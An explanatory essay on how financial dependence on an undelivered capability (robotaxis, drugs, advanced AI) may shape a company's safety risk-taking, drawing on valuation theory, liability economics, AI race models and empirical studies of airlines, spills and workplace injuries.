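# Financial pressure and safety at companies betting on automation

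## What does it mean for a company to depend on a capability it has not yet delivered?

A company is capability-dependent when most of its market value rests on a capability it has not yet delivered at scale. The capability might be a self-driving taxi, a drug still in trials, or an AI model good enough to take over work that people now do. Investors buy the shares because they expect the company to deliver the capability and earn a great deal from it. In the meantime, some of these companies lose money, others profit from an older business, and a few are funded by a rich parent company.

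If most of a company's worth depends on a capability it has not yet delivered, delay is expensive, and safety work often causes delay. A profitable incumbent, meaning an established company whose existing business earns enough to pay for its new bets, can more easily wait another year for test results. So one might expect the capability-dependent company to take more safety risk, meaning to make choices that raise the chance or the size of harm to people other than its owners. Whether it does is an empirical question, and people who argue about it tend to conflate losing money, running out of money, and having a share price that assumes something the company hasn't built. A company can be in any one of these conditions without the others.

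### Losses, cash and runway

The SEC's *What is an income statement?*, a guide by staff at the American securities regulator, describes net income as revenue minus expenses. Revenue is the value of what a company sold, and if expenses are larger, the company has a net loss. Operating profit or loss is a subtotal that counts the cost of making the product and running the business but leaves out interest, tax, and gains or losses on investments. Many companies also publish an "adjusted" operating figure, which leaves out further items that managers regard as unrepresentative, often the cost of paying staff in shares.

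The choice of measure matters because operating income and net income can move in opposite directions. In the third quarter of 2026, operating income at Alphabet, Google's parent, rose 30% to $40.58 billion while net income fell 24% to $26.47 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Search and cloud computing both grew. Net income fell mainly because Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on shares it holds in other companies, compared with a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier.

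Cash flow is the money that actually enters and leaves a company's bank account, and it can differ from profit. Accountants spread the cost of a factory over the years it lasts, but the company has to pay the builders up front. Paying employees in shares has the opposite effect, because it counts as an expense but uses no cash. Free cash flow is the cash left after a company has paid for its buildings and equipment. Tesla, which makes electric cars and is trying to make them drive themselves, reported net income of $787 million and free cash flow of $1.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Analysts had expected it to spend more cash than it brought in (Condon, 2026, *Tesla's Q3 profit drops as it prepares for possible merger*).

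When a company spends more cash than it takes in, the figure to watch is its burn rate. The SEC's glossary for start-ups (2024) defines this as the rate at which a company spends its cash, usually by the month. Cash in the bank divided by the monthly burn gives the runway, the time left before the money runs out.

A company is financially constrained when it cannot raise money cheaply enough to fund worthwhile investments, such as a second round of trials or a better braking system. A company with only six months of cash is not constrained if plenty of investors are willing to fund it. Myers and Majluf (1984) showed how a sound business can become constrained. Managers know more about the company than outsiders do, so outsiders may take a sale of new shares as a sign that the shares are overpriced, and offer less for them. If the discount is large enough, managers serve existing shareholders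 better by not selling, and the company forgoes a worthwhile investment.

### Splitting a company's value in two

A valuation is what investors and a company agree the company is worth, or what an analyst estimates it is worth. For a company on the stock market, it is the share price times the number of shares. In *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, the economist Stewart Myers (1976) proposed the standard way of dividing this value into two parts, V = V(A) + V(G), where V(A) is the market value of assets already in place and V(G) is the present value of future investment opportunities. He treated the opportunities as options. The company can wait and invest only if the result would be worth more than the outlay, so V(G) never falls below zero.

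For a company with one big bet, a cruder version will do:

value = worth of the existing business + (chance of delivering the capability × what delivery would be worth)

The last term is in today's money and net of whatever the company still has to spend to get there.

An imaginary company sells route-planning software to hauliers and is developing a driverless lorry. The software brings in $300 million a year. The company's operating costs, including the lorry programme, are $850 million, so its operating loss is $550 million, and $50 million of interest makes the net loss $600 million. If it uses cash at the same rate, $50 million a month, the $900 million it has in the bank gives it a runway of 18 months. Investors think that the software business would be worth $2 billion on its own, that a working lorry would be worth $40 billion, and that the company has a one in five chance of producing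 one. On these estimates, the company is worth $2 billion + (0.2 × $40 billion) = $10 billion, and four-fifths of that value depends on a lorry it is still developing.

If a test then goes badly and investors cut the chance of success to one in ten, the company's value falls by 40%, from $10 billion to $6 billion, even though it has lost no customers. If the same lorry programme belonged to an incumbent whose existing business is worth $200 billion, the bad test would also reduce its value by $4 billion, but that is less than 2% of the incumbent's $208 billion total. Whether managers facing a 40% drop behave differently from managers facing a 2% drop depends on their incentives, including the rule that owners can lose no more than they invested.

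Analysts do this calculation for real companies. In April 2026, the bank Morgan Stanley set a price target of $415 for a Tesla share, of which only $45 came from the core car business, according to the Miami Herald's *Morgan Stanley says Tesla stock upside looks limited after earnings* (2026). The investor site Longport's *Tesla's "Flywheel"* lists another $145 for network services, which include subscriptions to Tesla's driving software, $125 for the mobility business, and $60 for Optimus, a humanoid robot. The bank had halved the robot's value to reflect a 50% chance of success, so success would be worth about $120 a share. By subtraction, about $40 is left for Tesla's energy business.

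The undelivered part of the target includes $185, or 45%, for the robot and for mobility, which is mostly a bet on robotaxis. Adding the $145 for network services brings it to $330, about 80%. But Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its driving software by the autumn, according to Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026), so part of that $145 belongs to a product customers already pay for. Whether these numbers make Tesla capability-dependent depends on how one divides the $145. The value of the existing business is uncertain too. Morgan Stanley's pessimistic case, in which Tesla stays dependent on cars and its newer businesses create no value, was $131 a share, nearly three times the $45 it credited to cars in the main case. Its optimistic case was $826 a share.

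Myers thought the difference between the two kinds of asset was "more one of degree than kind", since even a factory is worth little unless someone keeps spending on it. Companies can likewise be more or less capability-dependent, and Tesla is heavily so by most accounts, including that of its chief executive. In an interview reported by Electrek (2022), Elon Musk said self-driving would decide whether Tesla was "worth a lot of money or worth basically zero". Two years later he told investors to think of the company "almost entirely in terms of solving autonomy" (Fortune, 2024). The research firm Morningstar has less incentive than Musk to promote this view. When it raised its estimate of Tesla's fair value from $300 to $400 a share, the main reasons it gave were robotaxis, the driving software and the robot.

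### Three conditions that come apart

The table places some companies by the three conditions. Several of the entries are judgements, especially in the last column.

| Company | Making a loss? | Short of cash? | Value resting on an undelivered capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit, 2018 | Yes, and Uber itself had an operating loss | Relied on a parent that was itself living on investors' money | Nearly all of the unit's value, some of Uber's |
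| Cruise under General Motors | Yes, inside a profitable carmaker | No, until GM stopped paying for robotaxis in December 2024 | Nearly all of Cruise's value, little of GM's |
| Waymo under Alphabet | Almost certainly, though Alphabet does not publish Waymo's own result | No | Most of Waymo's value, little of Alphabet's |
| Tesla | No, a thin profit | No | Probably most |
| A biotech company with one drug in trials | Usually, often with no sales at all | Often | Nearly all |
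| OpenAI and Anthropic | For most of their history | Not so far, but they have relied on new investment | Probably most |
| Google | No | No | A small part |

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows that a business can lose money without being short of cash. Investors valued it at $126 billion in February 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of a division called Other Bets, which had an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. Even if all of that revenue were Waymo's, the valuation would be about 85 times its annualized revenue. Yet Alphabet's operating income for the same quarter was $40.6 billion, even after absorbing the division's loss.

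A rich parent company helps only while it keeps paying, though, and its managers can decide to stop, as GM's did with Cruise. Alphabet lost $482 billion of market value the day after it published those results. Analysts attributed the fall to the search business, but Hong observed that Waymo now has to expand inside a company whose shareholders have just punished it for its spending, and that Waymo is relying more on outside money. In October, Waymo took out its first loan, for $5 billion.

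Tesla, by contrast, has no parent company to fund it and makes only a small profit. Its operating income in the third quarter was $718 million, or 2.6% of revenue, down from 5.8% a year before. Xinhua reported that Tesla blamed the fall mainly on AI and research spending, stock-based pay and lower income from regulatory credits, so the bet on autonomy is itself reducing profit. Tesla's cash could fall too. In April, Morgan Stanley expected the company to spend $26.1 billion on plant and equipment in 2026 and to burn $11.6 billion of cash over the year. A regulator who looked only at whether a company made a profit would not distinguish Tesla from Google.

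OpenAI and Anthropic fit the last column less neatly than a biotech company does, because they already sell AI models to many customers. Their investors are still waiting partly for a more capable model and partly for a business that covers the cost of building one.

Limits on borrowing help explain why the three conditions so often occur together. Myers argued that growth opportunities support less borrowing than assets in place. Suppose a company with no other assets owes its lenders $5 million and could spend $10 million on a project that would be worth $12 million. The project is worth doing, but if the owners put up the $10 million, the lenders take $5 million of the proceeds and the owners get back only $7 million, so they pass it up. Lenders anticipate this and lend less. They also have less to seize after a default. Sundaresan, Wang and Yang (2015) point out that a growth option may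 then be worth much less than a hard asset, because much of it may consist of what the staff know. Waymo has borrowed, but its loan comes to only about 4% of the February valuation. A company that can't borrow much against its prospects has to sell shares, and so faces the problem that Myers and Majluf described.

Losing money, running short of cash and depending on an undelivered capability tend to go together, but they are different conditions, and evidence about one may not apply to the others. A struggling airline loses money and is short of cash, but hardly any of its value rests on a capability it has not yet delivered. If struggling airlines skimp on maintenance, that is evidence about the effects of a cash shortage, but it reveals very little about Tesla, whose value depends on automation it has not yet delivered.

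### What counts as taking more safety risk

"More safety risk" also has several meanings, which researchers measure differently. One measure is spending on precaution, such as maintenance budgets, the number of safety staff, and hours of testing before a release. This measure is the closest to what managers decide, and it changes quickly when money gets tight. But companies choose what to count as "safety", outsiders seldom see the breakdown, and a company can spend a lot on precautions that don't work.

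Another is conduct, which covers broken rules, information withheld from regulators or customers, and tests that a company cut short. The usual data are inspectors' findings, fines and court records, but these include only the violations somebody caught. A company under heavy inspection can look worse than a careless one that nobody visits, and a company in a field with few rules will have few violations. Slowness is also hard to interpret. Musk said in April 2026 that "rigorous validation" was what limited the expansion of Tesla's robotaxis, the Miami Herald reported. Tesla might have been holding back for the sake of safety even though it had bet heavily on autonomy, or its software might equally not have been ready. One would need the test records to tell which.

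The third measure is harm itself, such as crashes, injuries, patients hurt by a drug, and customers who lost their savings. Harm is what everyone ultimately cares about, but it can be a badly misleading measure when accidents are rare. Suppose ordinary drivers have one fatal crash in every 100 million miles, which is close to the American figure. One company's driverless cars are exactly that safe, another's are five times as dangerous, and each company tests for 10 million miles. The safe company should expect 0.1 fatal crashes and the dangerous one 0.5. If crashes are independent, the dangerous company has about a 61% chance of finishing its tests without a fatal crash, compared with 90% for the safe company. The safe company has roughly a 10% chance of at least one fatal crash, which would make its measured rate at least ten times that of human drivers.

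A company's cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash for it to be 95% confident that they were no worse than human drivers. An Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in March 2018, but one death is statistically compatible with a programme that should have expected anywhere from 0.03 deaths to 5.6. The investigators' findings about how Uber ran its tests are far more informative than the count.

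Researchers can partly get around this by counting minor crashes, which happen more often. That works if companies with many minor crashes are also the ones likely to have major ones, and if all companies report minor crashes by the same rules. Researchers also have to divide by exposure, since a company that drives ten times as far will have more crashes at the same level of care. And they have to compare companies doing the same kind of work, since a company that only runs a search engine will have no crashes however careless it is. For the harms that most worry people about advanced AI, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, we hope for zero incidents at every developer, careful or not, so researchers can compare only the developers' precautions and conduct.

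## Why would financial dependence change how much safety risk a company takes?

A company's owners bear the expense or delay of its precautions, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders who might otherwise get hurt. Financial dependence can make precautions seem less worthwhile to the owners in several ways, most of which economists worked out decades ago while studying loans and accident law.

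### Gambling with lenders' money

Jensen and Meckling (1976) observed in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* that nobody will lend $100 million to a company whose owner has put in only $10,000. The owner would be tempted to make risky bets with large payoffs, because he would keep most of the gains and the lenders would bear most of the losses. Economists call this risk-shifting, and Jensen and Meckling compared it to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose only a small stake of his own.

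Suppose a company owes its lenders 100 and must choose between two projects that cost the same. One returns 110 for certain, so the lenders get their 100 and the owners get 10. The other returns either 180 or 20, with equal odds. At 180, the owners keep 80, and at 20, the lenders take all of it. On average, the owners get 40 and the lenders get 60. The risky project is worth 10 less in total, but the owners prefer it because they gain 30 on average, while the lenders lose 40.

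Lenders can anticipate this. In Jensen and Meckling's analysis, lenders who expect the owners to choose the bold project will lend only 60 in return for a promise of 100, so the owners bear the loss of 10 themselves. That gives owners a reason to limit their own choices, for instance by having an outsider audit the accounts or by accepting restrictions in the loan contract. But the restrictions can't cover everything, and lenders would more or less have to manage the company to protect themselves completely.

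This may not matter for safety. A gamble with lenders' money may not endanger anyone's health, and many capability-dependent companies have little debt, for the reasons Myers gave. If owners could shift losses only to lenders, a start-up funded entirely by selling shares would have no one to shift them to.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Shareholders have limited liability for the injuries their company causes, even if it has no debt. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) considers a company with a single shareholder and no loans. If the company causes an accident, the victims can claim everything it has, but they can't claim the shareholder's other wealth, so the shareholder has a reason to spend too little on precautions. Unlike lenders, accident victims, such as a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, can't negotiate protections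 with the company in advance.

Debt makes this worse. Under American bankruptcy law, secured lenders are paid before accident victims, and unsecured lenders share what is left with the victims. So if two companies have the same amount of capital, the one that borrowed more of it leaves less for victims.

The standard model of the problem comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Call the company's level of care x, its cost c(x), and the chance of an accident at that level p(x). An accident does harm H, and A is the most the company can lose. If the law makes the company pay for whatever harm it causes, it chooses x to minimise

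c(x) + p(x) × min(H, A)

To do best by everyone, the company would have to minimise c(x) + p(x) × H. It actually adds care until the last bit costs as much as it saves the company, which is where c′(x) = −p′(x) × min(H, A). When A is at least as large as H, this level of care is also best for everyone. When A is smaller, each reduction in the chance of an accident saves the company less than it saves everyone together. Since each extra precaution usually reduces the risk by less than the one before, the company stops adding them too early.

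Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, and who will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000. A $1,000 precaution that cut the chance of the accident by two percentage points would prevent $2,000 of expected harm but save this person only $600, so he would not take it. Having limited assets may also lead someone to take up an activity they should have avoided. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because it could never pay for them.

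The liability rule affects how much care companies with few assets take. If injurers must pay for every accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care, and beyond some point care rises with assets. A negligence rule, under which injurers pay only if they took less care than the law requires, encourages more care. A company that meets the standard owes nothing, so some companies that couldn't pay in full will still find it worth meeting. But courts have to know what level of care is adequate, which is hard when the technology is new.

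For simplicity, Shavell treated care as effort that uses no cash. When care costs money, a company close to bankruptcy pays for it partly with money that would have gone to victims if an accident happened, so care costs its owners less than the full price. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that such a company may take too much care as well as too little, and that greater wealth does not always lead to more care. However, a company that only wants to maximise its expected wealth takes too much care only if its assets nearly cover the harm. A small company that could cause a very large disaster still takes too little care.

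Owners can also choose how large A is. Hansmann and Kraakman describe tobacco and hazardous-waste companies putting dangerous activities into separate subsidiaries, and they cite research showing that the number of small firms in hazardous industries grew unusually fast between 1967 and 1980. That research did not report how many of the small firms belonged to larger ones. A rich parent can therefore relieve a subsidiary's shortage of cash without becoming liable for the harm the subsidiary does. Defenders of limited liability reply that companies rarely leave accident victims unpaid. That is somewhat reassuring about ordinary accidents, but it's weak evidence about disasters large enough to bankrupt the company, because those are rare.

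### Skipping a test to reach a milestone

The care model leaves out deadlines, which may matter most for a capability-dependent company. Suppose a start-up will be worth $100 million if it misses a milestone and $2 billion if it hits it. Skipping a safety test would save time and raise the chance of hitting the milestone by 10 percentage points, which is worth $190 million to the owners (10% of the $1.9 billion difference). It would also add 5 percentage points to the chance of an accident that costs other people $5 billion, which adds $250 million in expected harm.

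Since 250 is more than 190, the start-up should run the test. But its owners can't lose more than the company is worth, which is at most 2,000, so the extra accident risk costs them an expected 100 at most. That is less than 190, so they skip the test. They would skip it even if the accident cost other people 50,000, because their own loss would be no larger.

An incumbent worth 20,000, with the same 190 to gain, could pay the 5,000 in full. Its owners bear the whole expected harm of 250, which is more than the gain, so it runs the test. So far, this is just the judgment-proof problem with a deadline added.

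Now suppose 10,000 of the incumbent's share value depends on the milestone. The extra 10-point chance of reaching it by skipping the test is then worth 1,000. An accident would cost the incumbent 5,000 in damages and could also wipe out the 10,000, so the expected cost of skipping is at most 750. The incumbent therefore skips the test, even though it is profitable, has plenty of cash and would compensate every victim. With these numbers, it starts skipping once more than 5,000, or a quarter of its value, depends on the milestone.

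Whether skipping the test is bad for society depends on where the 10,000 prize comes from. The incumbent pays for all the harm it does, so if the prize is entirely new wealth, its gain is also society's gain, and running the test would have been a mistake. But a milestone can also be valuable because it takes business from competitors. If the whole prize comes from them, their owners lose what the incumbent's owners gain, and the net effect on society is the 250 of expected harm. Skipping the test becomes harmful overall once more than half of the prize comes from rivals, assuming that an accident would wipe out the incumbent's prize and that the rivals would then win their share back.

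The start-up's choice is worse, because skipping the test leaves society at least 60 worse off even if the start-up's whole prize is new wealth. This calculation leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. That gain could be large if the product is a life-saving drug, and it would count in favour of speed.

A valuation that depends on a milestone can make a company less cautious even when it can pay for all the harm it does. But this is a problem for everyone else only if something else is also wrong, for example if what the company gains by reaching the milestone comes largely from rivals, or if no court will make it pay for the harm.

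### Running out of time or cash

A start-up has more reason to skip the test when it is running out of cash. With two years of cash, it could run the test, miss the milestone and try again. With three months of cash and no willing investors, missing the milestone means closing down. Economists call taking risks in this position "gambling for resurrection". Owners who expect to lose everything anyway lose nothing more if a gamble fails, so any gamble that might save the company looks better to them than caution.

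The classic case is the American thrifts, savings institutions that specialised in home loans. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) describes how rising interest rates wiped out much of the thrifts' capital around 1980, while competition reduced their expected future profits. Many used government-insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial property. A large number failed, and taxpayers had to bail out the insurance fund.

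But troubled banks generally reduce risk rather than gamble. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Bendavid, Palvia and Stulz found that distressed American banks slowed their lending, issued shares and cut dividends in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. They did so to a similar extent in both periods, although the regulations differed a lot, which suggests that their supervisors were not the only reason.

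Start-ups may find it harder to cut back in this way, though. A struggling bank can keep operating while making fewer loans, but a company that has yet to deliver its only product has no smaller business it could run instead.

Lack of cash can also reduce safety when a company's owners aren't gambling. Say a repair costs $1 million today and would save the company an expected $1.3 million in damages a year from now. A company that can raise money at 10% values that saving at $1.18 million today and makes the repair. A financially constrained company that has to pay 40% values it at $0.93 million and puts the repair off, even though its owners would bear the full cost of the accident. Debt can also make owners unwilling to fund a costly repair, since it can be the kind of worthwhile project that Myers's indebted owners pass up.

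Small companies are also at a disadvantage with precautions that cost about the same whatever the company's size, such as a crash simulator. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, predicts less of this spending in crowded markets because its benefit shrinks with a company's output.

### Racing a rival

Competition can lead companies to cut precautions even when none of them is short of money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its project succeeds with probability s or otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds,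 and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1, which is total safety. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If enmity, e, falls to 0.5 while μ stays at 1, two teams choose total safety. If two teams can see each other's capabilities, with μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a close race is the most dangerous.

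The model doesn't include money. One way to add it is to let e vary between companies, although Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same value. A company with a large existing business can lose the race and carry on, but for a capability-dependent company, coming second may be nearly as bad as failing altogether, so its e would be higher.

There is some evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a game imitating an AI race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they had fallen behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This evidence is about individuals in a simplified game, and a company's board may be more or less cautious.

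Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the contest for a prize from the fact that each developer bears only part of the danger it creates. In the main scenario, three developers race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power they devote to research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The contest accounts for 65% of the difference in risk, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead. (These are averages, because the answer depends on which cause one removes first.)

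These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and set how strongly the developers compete so that they would choose to race at the assumed speed. But the reasoning applies directly to the incumbent's milestone. If every developer slows down equally, each keeps its chance of winning, so the part of the prize that would come from rivals gives the group no reason to hurry. A developer that slows down alone gives up that chance, and in Gan's model it achieves much less than a common rule would.

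A funding deadline can rush a company the way competition does, even when the company has no close rival. But investors can postpone the deadline, while a rival has little reason to wait.

### What makes dependent companies careful

Suppose the start-up's investors are patient and would pay for a second attempt, so the company is worth 1,500 after a miss instead of 100. Skipping the test would then gain the owners only 0.10 × 500 = 50, while the extra accident risk would cost them at least 0.05 × 1,500 = 75. So they run the test, even though the company still couldn't pay for a 5,000 accident. Patient investors can make a company more careful without any change in the law.

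Expected profits discourage risk-taking partly by giving a company something to lose. Demsetz and colleagues define franchise value as the present value of the profits a company can expect from staying in business, after covering all its costs, including the cost of capital. In their example, an imaginary bank with little capital and no franchise value lends to a risky technology start-up. The start-up becomes the leader of its industry, and lending to it becomes very profitable. Insolvency would now destroy those profits, so the bank's owners stop making risky loans and build up capital. In a sample of more than 100 American bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994, those with more franchise value held more capital and safer assets. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, had earlier tested whether losing franchise value made banks take more risk.

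For capability-dependent companies, caution can destroy franchise value as well as protect it. Demsetz and colleagues measure franchise value by comparing a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. A company whose shares are worth many times its buildings and equipment would score very highly, which seems to imply that it should be especially careful. But caution protects a bank's franchise value because the profits keep coming if nothing goes wrong, whereas the start-up loses its 2,000 if it merely misses its milestone.

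Which effect is stronger depends on how close the company is to success. If the start-up has a 95% chance of hitting the milestone, skipping the test can add at most 5 points, worth 95 to the owners. An accident after hitting the milestone would cost them 2,000, so the extra 5% chance of one from skipping the test costs them 100. Because this is more than they could gain, they run the test. A company would therefore probably become more careful as its capability gets closer to working, provided its fear of a rival doesn't grow at the same time.

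A company with one product has no other business to support it after an accident. A carmaker can close its robotaxi unit and go on selling cars, but for a robotaxi start-up, a single death might lead to a suspended permit and then the end of the company. The owners still can't lose more than they invested, and an investor with stakes in 50 start-ups can absorb the loss of one. The managers usually can't, because their jobs, their reputations and much of their wealth depend on the company. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997), in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, argue that managers' dislike of risk can offset the owners' appetite for it. Stock options weaken this restraint, because they pay off when the share price rises sharply but their value can't drop below zero, however far the price falls.

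Reputation encourages safety when people can tell a careful company from a careless one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses this to explain why drug companies rarely compete by cutting safety, despite strong pressure to reach the market first. Doctors and patients prefer medicines with a proven record, careless companies face large lawsuits, and regulators won't approve a drug without extensive tests. Skipping a test that is required for sale lowers a company's chance of hitting the milestone. Customers find it much harder to judge the safety of an AI model. Employees see more, and a company whose value depends on a few hundred scarce engineers has reason to worry about what they think, at least if they care more about safety than about their shares.

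Profit doesn't always make a company cautious. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many profitable banks bought untested financial instruments and lost heavily. *Bank Profitability and Risk-Taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2015) explains this with a model in which a profitable core business lets a bank borrow more and so take larger risks outside that business. A profitable incumbent can fund a much larger risky investment than a start-up can, even though it has more to lose.

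### How to tell the mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same company, but they imply different patterns of behaviour.

| Mechanism | Safety should be weakest when | Safety should improve when |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-shifting onto lenders | The company has a lot of debt | It repays the debt, or lenders impose tighter conditions |
| Judgment-proofness | The possible harm far exceeds what the company is worth | Owners put in more capital, or a rich parent becomes liable |
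| Gambling for resurrection | The cash is nearly gone and nobody will invest | The company secures new funding |
| Inability to pay | Money is expensive and so is the precaution | Cash arrives from any source |
| Racing | A rival is close | Rivals slow down too |
| Value that depends on a milestone | The milestone is near but uncertain, even at a rich company | The company hits it, or investors accept a delay |

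The kind of precaution a company neglects can also suggest why it neglects it. A judgment-proof company has good reason to prevent the small accidents it would have to pay for, but neglects to guard against the rare disaster that would bankrupt it, so its record on minor crashes could look excellent. A company that can't afford safety is likely to cut expensive precautions, such as maintenance and test staff. Lack of cash does not explain well why a company would mislead a regulator, because telling the truth costs little unless it would delay the product.

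Large funding rounds may offer the clearest way to compare these explanations. If a company was taking risks to survive or couldn't pay for precautions, its safety work should improve once it has several years of cash. If it was racing a rival, the money should make little difference, or might let it move faster. And if the new investors paid a price that assumes a milestone by a certain date, the company could have more cash than ever and a stronger reason to skip safety tests.

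## What do studies of airlines and factories show about money and safety?

The largest studies of money and safety cover airlines, factories and companies that handle oil or chemicals, because these have many accidents and keep fairly good records of them. Most of the studies find that companies become somewhat less safe when money is short. A smaller group finds that safety is worst when a company is only just reaching a profit target, which can happen even when it has plenty of cash.

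### Airlines with thin profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. For each airline and year, she compared the number of accidents with the previous year's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue). An accident was any event that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. She adjusted for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in air safety over the period.

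A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a typical difference in the sample) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The average airline had only 1.3 accidents a year, so the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size.

The link between profit and accidents became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the period. This makes it less plausible that the link exists only because well-run airlines both make money and avoid crashes, unless the quality of an airline's management changed over time.

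The effect seemed to come mostly from the smaller airlines. Profit made no clear difference at the six largest. Accidents were too rare to show that this contrast was real, so Rose also used reported incidents (hazards that stop short of an accident), which were nearly 30 times as common. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra point of margin went with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2–3% fewer at medium-sized ones, but slightly more at the largest.

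Incident counts depend on what airlines choose to report, and a careful airline may report more. International flights had only 1–5% as many reported incidents as comparable domestic flights, probably in part because the regulator was less likely to notice a missing report. If struggling airlines leave out more incidents than healthy ones, low profits harm safety more than Rose's figures suggest.

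Rose also found that small airlines with more working capital, meaning short-term assets minus short-term debts, reported more incidents. A simple shortage of cash doesn't explain this result, and Rose found it hard to interpret. Her evidence for a link with safety is stronger for profit than for cash in the bank.

Earlier researchers had mostly found no link. In a later review, *Fear of Flying?* (1991), Rose attributed this to small samples, such as one of 11 airlines followed for two four-year periods. She also reported that William Evans had reproduced her result for total accidents with nearly 100 carriers. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, added more years after 1978, when the United States stopped controlling fares and routes, and again found an inverse relationship.

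Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, studied the whole American airline industry month by month and found that accidents and incidents rose with fuel prices, short-term interest rates and stock-market volatility. Managers' decisions explained the pattern better than errors by stressed staff, but he measured both indirectly, using health and safety violations for managers' decisions and employees' online reviews for stress. Industry-wide figures also can't show whether the airlines with the worst finances were the ones having the accidents.

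### When cash suddenly arrives or disappears

Accidents cost money. A company that spills oil has to pay for the clean-up, so low cash flow and spills would be correlated even if a lack of cash never caused a spill. Economists call this reverse causation. Rose partly avoids this problem by using the previous year's profits, since this year's crash can't reduce last year's earnings.

Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, did the same with American spills from 1990 to 2012. When a company's cash flow rose by one standard deviation, it had about 2% fewer spills that year and about 3% fewer the next. The first figure could partly reflect clean-up costs, which reduce cash flow in the year of a spill, but the second is harder to explain that way. Spills caused by operator error were linked to the current year's cash flow, and those caused by equipment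 failure to the previous year's. This may be because overworked staff make mistakes right away, while neglected equipment takes time to fail.

These effects are small. A standard deviation of cash flow in this sample was 62% of a company's assets, and a swing that large changed the number of spills by only 2% or 3%. The spill records are also incomplete, and slightly more than half of the reports came from the company or person responsible.

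A better test needs a change in a company's cash that has nothing to do with its safety. In 2004, the United States briefly let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave a windfall to companies with profits abroad. If spills then fall more at those companies than at similar ones without foreign profits, the extra cash is a likely reason. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. Cohn and Deryugina also looked at companies that happened to have large loans falling due when credit markets froze in 2007. Spills fell after the windfall and rose after the credit freeze, mostly with a delay of a year or more. The estimated effects were considerably larger than 2–3%, but less precise.

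In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) had already applied both tests to injuries at American workplaces between 2002 and 2009, and added a third based on oil prices. When oil prices rise, a company that produces oil has more cash to spend on its other businesses, so they counted injuries only at workplaces unrelated to oil production. In all three tests, more cash meant fewer injuries. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow, about 15% of assets in their sample, would cut the injury rate by 8–12%.

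Each test has faults. The oil test covers only 19 companies. In the credit-freeze test, injury trends at the two groups of workplaces already differed before 2008. When Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces only within the same industry, the tax result was no longer statistically significant in one of two models. But the three events affected largely different companies, so a single hidden factor is unlikely to explain all three results.

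Cohn and Wardlaw also estimated that each injury cost the company about $99,000, through higher wages for dangerous work, lost production and other effects. They warn that this figure rests on many assumptions. If it is roughly right, owners bore much of the cost of poor safety. This suggests that these companies put off spending they would have liked to make, because owners who were gambling with other people's safety would have expected to escape most of that cost.

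China toughened its Environmental Protection Law in 2014, removing a cap on pollution fines and letting officials charge them daily until a plant complied. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dying to Survive* that polluting companies paid for compliance partly by cutting safety. They estimate that industrial accidents in heavily polluting industries rose by about 60% relative to cleaner ones. Among listed companies, safety spending at heavy polluters also fell relative to spending at other companies.

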